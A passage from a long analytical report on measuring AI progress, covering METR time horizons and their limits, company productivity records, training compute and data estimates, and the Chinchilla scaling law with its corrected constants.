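The formula assumes that every system can be placed on one line from less to more capable, although one system may be better at vision and another at code. This simplification is tolerable because systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The formula also assumes that the same S shape applies to every benchmark, so that going from 50% to 73% always represents the same gain as going from 88% to 95%. Without this second assumption, the scores would still rank the systems but wouldn't determine how far apart they are. There is also little data compared with a school exam: about 50 benchmarks and 200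 systems, most of which took only a minority of the tests.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Under Naam's rule of five points per doubling, that implies the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The *METR Time Horizons* figure of 10-fold a year corresponds to a doubling every 3.6 months. The similar results support the arithmetic, but they don't show whether either scale tracks useful work.

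### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's formula is almost the same as Epoch AI's. The important difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by the time people need to do it, whereas Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's method and applied it in four steps.

1. People with relevant expertise attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The original tasks came from two existing sets, one of software work and one of machine-learning research, plus 66 new shorter tasks.

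2. Each AI system attempts the same tasks, and METR records its success rate.

3. A logistic curve relates success to the logarithm of human time t:

P(success) = σ(β × (log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t))

4. The fit gives h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic system that was among the best in early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found an h of around 50 minutes.

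The same curve gives the 80% horizon if we set the success probability to 0.8 and solve for t, which gives h divided by 2<sup>1.39/β</sup>. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. But the ratio can vary between systems, so we can't use a fixed ratio to convert a forecast for one success rate into a forecast for the other. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first results for that system as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as those of older systems.

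In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is too low a bar to show reliable performance, and that the tasks cover only software. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. These are fair points about how people read the chart, and METR makes similar ones, but they don't count against the growth rate, which is similar at both success rates.

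### The limits of the 2026 task set

A test can locate a system's limit only if the system fails some of the tasks. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best systems failed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set in January to include 31 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as already nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and Lee notes that the confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. An apparent acceleration based on that figure could be due to chance.

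The human times are another weak point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating those times as exact. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that many people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

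This stability arises because multiplying every human time by the same number shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler says METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, though he couldn't test this. Suppose the people who did the 16-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The long tasks would then take the one-hour group 32 hours. Progress from the one-hour tasks to the long ones would be five doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter than the published one.

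The tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences. A computer can score every task, so few involve open-ended problems or value judgments. The system doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, rarely has to use a limited resource efficiently, and is seldom penalised much for a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and he criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people. His conclusion is too strong if the chart is used only to measure progress on checkable software tasks, because even considerable errors in the human times would change the doubling time little. He is more convincing when he is read as warning that progress on these tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues themselves found much lower performance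 on less structured, "messier" tasks.

### The update of November 2026

METR addressed both problems in an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public systems on capabilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but systems remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

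For one of the judgement tasks, METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. METR staff considered none of the designs useful, but the designs had improved. METR rated the newest systems, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another task, systems graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

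These results show a gap in level, but they are much weaker evidence of a gap in speed. The step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" isn't measured in any unit, so nobody can compare it with a doubling of the time horizon. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

How developers train current systems is a likely cause of the gap. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the result at once, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm and experts may disagree about it. If this explanation is right, training helps most on the benchmarks that are easiest to score, so those benchmarks will overstate progress elsewhere.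 Evidence from inside the companies may have the same problem. METR found that an internal index at Anthropic was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argued in November 2026 that company data contradict the familiar charts. Google published figures on its employees' use of AI when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI published monthly figures in September and a longer series in November. From these figures, Naam calculates that the time horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original AI 2027 scenario, an influential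 forecast of very fast progress, overestimated time horizons by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives several months of success rates for agents working alone on research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would have taken a person. The table below adds the horizons these figures imply. The calculation places each group at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's logistic curve through the two points.

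| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, so the same records can support a claim of either rapid or slow progress. The 80% values are less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the shorter group. Still, they agree with Naam's statement that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

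An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with task length. A researcher may give an agent a vague instruction, ask for something impossible, or connect it to a broken tool. Suppose 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, and METR's curve with a β of 0.6 describes the rest. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must succeed on 94% of the rest, so the 80% horizon is about one twenty-fifth of h instead of one fifth. If 20% or more of tasks fail this way, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, so his 16 minutes depends on how many failures he attributed to the tasks.

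Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a task. An expert in the same field may finish up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. If the companies' figures refer to their own researchers, who know the code, a ten-hour task on METR's scale could be a one-hour task on OpenAI's. That would reduce the factor of 33 to about 3. The horizons that Naam compares with workplace records are also estimates, calculated from ECI using the rule that links it to METR's results. Errors in that rule make the gap larger or smaller.

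A change in the tasks could explain why the gap is growing, but a constant difference in timing can't. METR gives every system the same problems, while OpenAI's researchers decide each month which tasks to give their agents. As they come to trust the agents, they may assign harder or vaguer tasks of the same estimated length, and the success rate would then understate the agents' improvement. They could also learn to avoid tasks that agents tend to fail, and the success rate would then overstate it. A fixed sample of real tasks, timed by the same people and repeated with each new system, would distinguish between these possibilities.

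Even with these allowances, Naam's main point is well supported. In October, agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at a company that builds some of the best agents. OpenAI reported that its systems do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. But the data don't support his statement that the charts are "wrong" if the charts are meant only to measure success on checkable problems. He allows that they may be right in that narrow sense.

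Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished systems to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Code is easier to test than a message to a colleague, yet the agents did worse on the coding tasks. Those tasks may have been longer or more tightly connected to other software. A model that only divides work into checkable and uncheckable would miss this pattern.

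### Counting money and finished work

METR has proposed an output measured in money rather than pass or fail, which avoids some of these problems. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. The calculation includes the costs of experiments, human labour and running the agent.

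METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language system as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. Using interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI system, METR calculated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. Six AI systems then tried to improve on a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend. METR checked the apparent gains of two older systems, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The systems' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

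The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and a single contest with a clear score is far from ordinary research. But the measure is useful for a model of progress because its unit doesn't depend on who built the test, and it puts human work, experimental compute and the price of the AI on one scale. It also shows that agents often do well with small budgets and then fall behind as the budget grows, a weakness that a success rate can hide.

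Workplace records need similar care, because activity is easier to count than results. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. TechRadar points out that more research activity doesn't by itself show that science is progressing faster. An agent can produce work that seems complete but contains mistakes a person must then find.

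*The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) drew on records from over 10,000 developers and was published by Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes but completed only 21% more tasks, and reviews of the changes took 91% longer. Because this wasn't an experiment, the teams that adopted AI may have differed in other ways. Still, counting code changes would show a gain more than four times as large as counting completed tasks would.

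Effects on the wider economy come later still. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers from 2023 and 2024 to official records. Many of the workers used chatbots and reported saving time, about 3% on average, but their earnings and recorded hours hadn't changed measurably. This shows that people can adopt a technology quickly while the usual economic statistics stay the same. The study predates the agents of 2026, so it can't show how those agents affect employment.

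### What a model has to reproduce

A model of AI progress should explain three findings from the evidence above. Time horizons on checkable software tasks have grown about tenfold a year since 2024. Results on tasks that need judgement are lower at any given date and appear to be improving more slowly, although only the difference in level is well established. Economic effects lag behind test scores and have so far been smaller than one would expect from the scores.

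A single capability variable can fit the growth in time horizons but not the other two facts. A model needs at least one more variable, for the share of work people still have to do. Suppose agents make 70% of a job ten times faster and leave the other 30% unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37 of the original time, so it goes 2.7 times faster. If agents made their part a hundred times faster instead of ten, the whole job would go only 3.3 times faster. Output rises much further only when agents take over some of the remaining 30%, which includes deciding what to do and checking whether it worked.

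The length of the delay depends on how fast that remaining share shrinks, which no current benchmark measures directly. OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work comes closest, but it covers one company for a few months. A modeler can use it to rule out the assumption that a longer time horizon immediately leads to more finished work. The record is too short to estimate when finished work will catch up with the time horizon.

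## Records of compute, data and research effort

A model of AI progress also needs a record of the compute, data and research effort that developers used to get their results. Training compute is the best-documented input, but records of it have become worse since 2024 because the leading companies now disclose little about their newest systems. Records of data and research effort are much sparser.

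### How analysts estimate training compute

If a developer publishes the size of its network and the amount of training text, analysts can estimate the computation used in training. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each adjustable number in the network. The largest Llama 3.1 system, from Meta, has 405 billion such numbers and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

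Without those figures, analysts estimate compute from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 peaks at just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If utilisation was 30%, the low ends of these ranges imply 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the high ends 4.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute is even harder to estimate for some other systems, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora Turbo, for which the high estimate is 100 times the low one.

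Reinforcement learning makes utilisation harder to estimate, because the system must generate attempts before learning from them, and generating text uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for the initial training on text. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from work done after the initial training, so this uncertainty matters more than it used to.

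### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language systems has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The growth rate is more certain than the individual estimates, because a factor-of-two error at one end of a six-year series changes the annual rate by only about 12%.

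Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for part of the increase in spending and leaves a factor of 2.5 for running more chips in parallel. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for a little over half of the growth in compute, better chips for about a quarter and longer runs for about a fifth. The split is rough because the three rates cover different periods.

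These components won't all keep growing. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on current trends the leading developers will reach that length around 2027. If run length then stops growing and no other component grows faster to compensate, growth in training compute will fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Chip supply is another constraint, because the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Training runs that grow 5-fold a year therefore need twice as large a share of new chips each year. A model that includes only total training compute can't represent either limit.

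### Compute for experiments

Companies use most of their research compute to test ideas in smaller runs, generate synthetic data and train systems they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, about 10% of it on the final training runs of released systems. The total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. The reports also mentioned $1 billion of research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years and counted $2 billion.

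Denain and Wu found similar proportions at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their R&D compute spending before selling shares in Hong Kong. Final runs took 12.3% of that spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video system whose cost Denain and Wu had to guess, and it falls to about 12% without that family of systems. The OpenAI estimate is more credible because all three companies, despite very different budgets, spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final runs.

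These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations are probably different. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people fix errors or wait for the next run. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the operations.

A company's total compute is a poor substitute for its research compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold in a year, from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. But R&D used roughly half of the compute in 2025, compared with almost three quarters of compute spending in 2024, so research compute grew only about 3-fold. Estimates of Google DeepMind's capacity range from 1 million to 2.5 million chips because outsiders don't know how Google divides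 its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses.

Company accounts are starting to improve this record. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a public share sale, includes its spending on compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, that spending rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least 66% of the later figure went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides compute between these uses, so readers can't tell from the filing how much went to experiments.

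### Data

Training text has an obvious unit, the token. A few developers publish their totals, but most closed developers have stopped. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Llama 3.1 on 52 times as many in 2024, or growth of about 2.6-fold a year.

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI expected developers to run out of high-quality human text before 2026. They revised this in 2024, after other researchers had found that filtered web pages work about as well as edited sources and that systems can learn from the same text several times. They now estimated the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. If training sets grew 2.6-fold a year from the size of Llama 3.1's, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027. A tenfold error in the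 estimated stock would move that date by only about two and a half years.

The effect of running out of text is much less clear. Bengio and colleagues list data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training systems on data the systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. A modeler would need to know how much of this data developers already use and how much it helps, but neither figure is public for the leading systems.

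When a developer has one system write training text for another, generating this synthetic data takes compute. An analyst who adds up compute and data may therefore count the same expense twice.

The record is worst for reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and simulated workplaces in which systems practise. Tokens are a poor unit of measurement here because a system can attempt one task thousands of times, and it may learn more from a hard task with a reliable checker than from many easy ones. Spending would be a workable substitute, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. They suggest starting with the revenue of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI, though this would leave out everything developers build for themselves.

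### Research effort

The simplest measure of research effort is headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. These counts include salespeople and lawyers, so they reflect the growth of research staff only if the mix of jobs stayed the same.

Headcount also misses the work that AI systems now do. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude, Anthropic's own system, wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Research effort per person has probably risen, although a headcount measure assumes it is constant. The increase is surely less than 45-fold, since code is only one part of research and its volume is a poor guide to its value.

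Cunningham and colleagues combine people and machines in one measure:

g<sub>R</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> S<sub>i</sub> × g<sub>i</sub>

Here g<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of research effort, g<sub>i</sub> is the growth rate of input i, and S<sub>i</sub> is that input's share of R&D spending. The formula assumes that companies divide their budgets to get the most research for their money. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year and experimental compute 3.3-fold, research effort grows at a rate between the two, so the unknown shares have little effect on the estimate.

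Records of spending on each input matter a lot once one input grows much faster than the rest. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If this use averaged 1% of R&D spending over those months, its growth added about 5% to research effort; if it averaged 5%, its growth added about 26%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share of R&D spending at any company.

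An analyst who used total R&D spending would not need shares, but would have to correct the total for changing prices. Compute gets cheaper every year while researchers' pay doesn't fall, and no existing price index covers that combination.

### Few systems have both an input and an output

Even good records of inputs and outputs are of limited use if they cover different systems. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but concluded that the data couldn't support the analysis without strong assumptions, so he audited the data instead. His sample has 62 systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. It includes 27 closed systems and 35 open-weight ones, whose trained networks anyone can download.

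| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and METR time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Training compute only | 1 | 35 |
| METR time horizon only | 19 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both figures, too few to separate the effect of compute from those of better algorithms, more data or a different developer. The gaps also aren't random. Training compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. A relation fitted to the seven would therefore describe the period before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning.

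Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. He calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks or methods are biased, all 52 results may share that bias, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose the systems partly to relate compute to capability. That choice affects both headline figures. The 52 METR results match two horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of the 26 closed systems that METR measured, so they describe far fewer than 52 separate evaluations. Starting from the Epoch Capabilities Index would show less dependence on METR and probably more systems with both figures.

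The finding about missing compute is better supported. Cunningham and colleagues independently report that compute figures have been scarce since 2024, and they ask companies to publish them. METR could partly fill the gap without any company's cooperation by testing the 35 open-weight systems for which analysts have already estimated compute. This would raise the number of matched systems from 7 to 42. The open-weight systems trail the best closed ones, but testing them would show how the time horizon varies with compute over a wide range.

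### When a new version of a test changes the trend

Long records have another weak point, which is the join between old and new versions of a test. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the original time horizon scale and version 1.1. He fitted the line

log<sub>2</sub>(new horizon) = α + β × log<sub>2</sub>(old horizon)

If β were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same number, and growth rates would be identical on both scales. Costa found a β of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. For the same systems, a horizon that doubles every seven months on the old scale would double every 5.8 months on the new one. An analyst who used old values for early systems and new values for later ones could create a bend in the trend where none exists.

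Seven systems are too few to estimate the size of this effect precisely. Leaving out one system at a time gives values of β from 1.126 to 1.275, and the confidence interval only just excludes 1. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them would normally make β look smaller than it is, although errors that both versions share could have a different effect.

His second comparison shows that the answer can depend on the formula the analyst chooses. Six systems had scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options. The slope was 0.976 when Costa converted scores with the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI and METR also use. It was 1.312 on raw percentages and 1.984 on their logarithms. The logistic result suggests a simple shift in difficulty, but its interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so Costa could easily have missed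 a real difference. The two tests also demand different kinds of reasoning, so no conversion makes them fully equivalent.

With six or seven shared systems, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure is about 25% or more. A 10% error still matters in a forecast that spans many doublings, because it adds or removes one doubling in every ten. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 shared systems in the MMLU comparison and 31 in the METR comparison, assuming that additional systems are as noisy and as widely spread as the present ones. Test designers could manage with fewer by choosing systems from across the whole range of ability.

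### Inputs that rise together

Even if every developer published exact figures, it would still be hard to tell which input caused the progress, because the inputs have all grown exponentially at the same time.

In the example below, training compute (T), research effort (R) and the time horizon all start at 1. Research effort doubles every year. Compute and the horizon grow 4-fold a year through year 3, after which compute stops growing. In model A, the horizon is proportional to T, and research effort has no effect. In model B, the horizon is proportional to √T × R, so compute and research effort each account for half of its growth through year 3, measured on a log scale.

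| Year | Compute | Research effort | Horizon in model A | Horizon in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| 5 | 64 | 32 | 64 | 256 |

Both models fit the first four rows perfectly, as does any model in which the horizon is T<sup>a</sup> × R<sup>b</sup> and 2a + b = 2. More years of the same growth wouldn't distinguish them, because research effort would still equal the square root of compute. The two models make very different predictions for what happens when compute stops growing.

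Real inputs don't grow exactly together, and the small deviations contain some information. If compute grew 5-fold in one year instead of 4-fold, model A would predict a horizon 12% longer than model B would. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is far too wide to reveal that difference. Averaging over many systems reduces random error, but not error that comes from using the same tasks for all of them.

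Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year. They multiply 1.5-fold growth from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, then round down. They warn that each factor is uncertain. Even exact factors would not separate the causes of this growth, because more hardware also speeds up the search for better algorithms.

The same problem arises when a single system does unexpectedly well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed that progress was speeding up. He noted that an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company might not be able to repeat, could also explain the result. According to Globaia, METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, and ruled out faster growth in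 training compute as a cause. Outsiders can't confirm that compute wasn't a cause without Anthropic's compute figures.

A change in the growth of one input would be better evidence. If training runs stop getting longer around 2027, compute growth in the example would fall from 4-fold to about 2.9-fold a year. With research effort still doubling, the horizon would grow 2.9-fold a year in model A and 3.4-fold in model B. After three years, the horizon predicted by model B would be about 1.7 times as long as the one predicted by model A. METR could detect that gap only if its error ranges were much narrower than they were for Claude Opus 4.6.

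## Controlled training experiments: scaling laws and the removal of single innovations

Researchers who can't separate the causes of progress in historical records can vary those causes in experiments. They train many networks, changing one input or method at a time and keeping everything else the same. They can also test combinations that never existed, such as a 2012 design trained on text collected in the 2020s. A frontier training run costs too much to repeat, so the experiments use far smaller networks, and any conclusion about the leading systems is an extrapolation.

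### The Chinchilla scaling law

Most of these experiments use loss as their output. A language system gives each possible next token a probability p. The loss is the average of −ln p for the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 networks on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The networks had from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. The team fitted this formula to the final losses:

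L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, which the team put at 1.69, is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the penalty for limited training text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. (A and β have nothing to do here with the efficiency and research symbols of earlier sections.)

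The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a system with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.083 and its data penalty 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.94, or a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so doubling either input doubles the compute. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.018, and doubling the data by 0.029.

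These two gains should have been about equal. If adding data improves the model more than using the same amount of compute to add parameters, the developer should have trained a smaller network on more text. The published formula therefore implies that Chinchilla was not the best system for its compute budget.

### Correcting the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the reason. They recovered 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again:

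| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 |

Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, as a lead author later confirmed. The published confidence intervals were a warning sign, because intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

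With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, and doubling either the parameters or the training tokens lowers it by about 0.017. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used and the team's two other methods had suggested. The uncorrected formula implied about 70. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that 20 was also close to optimal on the Pile, a different collection of text.

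The individual constants are still uncertain. The standard error of B, for example, is more than half its value. Extrapolation is a bigger problem for a model of progress. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test that fitted the formula to the lower-compute runs in the original data and used it to predict the runs with more compute, up to 50 times as much. The formula had fitted the full dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

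### Why a better split counts as algorithmic progress

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Training works best when this rate falls on a schedule that matches the length of the run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all runs, so results taken partway through a run looked worse than those from a short run with a matching schedule would have. Many of the Kaplan team's networks also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and trends among very small networks differ from those among larger ones.

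Chinchilla was a test of the new advice, with about the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, over 7 points more than Gopher. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, and a run with the best split would reach that loss with about half the compute. By definition, algorithmic efficiency A therefore roughly doubled, without a new network design or better text.

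The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a newer rule for updating its parameters and stored them more precisely during training. Together, these two changes improved results in a test on a smaller network. The hundreds of small runs are therefore better evidence for the split than the comparison between the two large systems.

### Scarce text and cheap answers

Hoffmann and colleagues expected their law to hold for other datasets only if training made no more than one pass through the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) starts from a similar law, fitted to a public web collection called C4. For Gopher's compute budget, this law gives 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's split. How much a model gains from training on the same token a second or tenth time is still an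 open question.

Suppose a developer has 100 times Chinchilla's compute but still only 1.4 trillion tokens of text. If repeated text is as good as new text, the developer can train on those tokens about nine times, and the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.89. If repeated text is worthless, the whole increase in compute has to go into a larger network, and the loss is 1.91. A run with enough new text would reach that loss with only 20 times Chinchilla's compute, so a shortage of text could waste up to four fifths of the compute. The actual value of repeated text lies between these extremes. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), dozens of passes through a carefully filtered dataset work less well than fewer passes through a larger, lower-quality one.

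The split between parameters and data that makes the best use of training compute is also rarely the best one for a business. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train small networks on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller networks cost less to run. With the corrected constants, a network half Chinchilla's size could match its loss after training on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30% more compute, but each answer would take half as much. Generating a token takes about a third of the operations needed to train on one, so the smaller network would make up for the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. An analyst who looks only at training compute and loss would record this sensible choice as a fall in efficiency.

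### Removing innovations one at a time

The split between parameters and data is one of many methods that changed. In a statistical study, Ho and colleagues estimated that pretraining, the initial training on text, became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They ran experiments called ablations, in which they replaced one component of a small modern network at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

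The team replaced five kinds of component:

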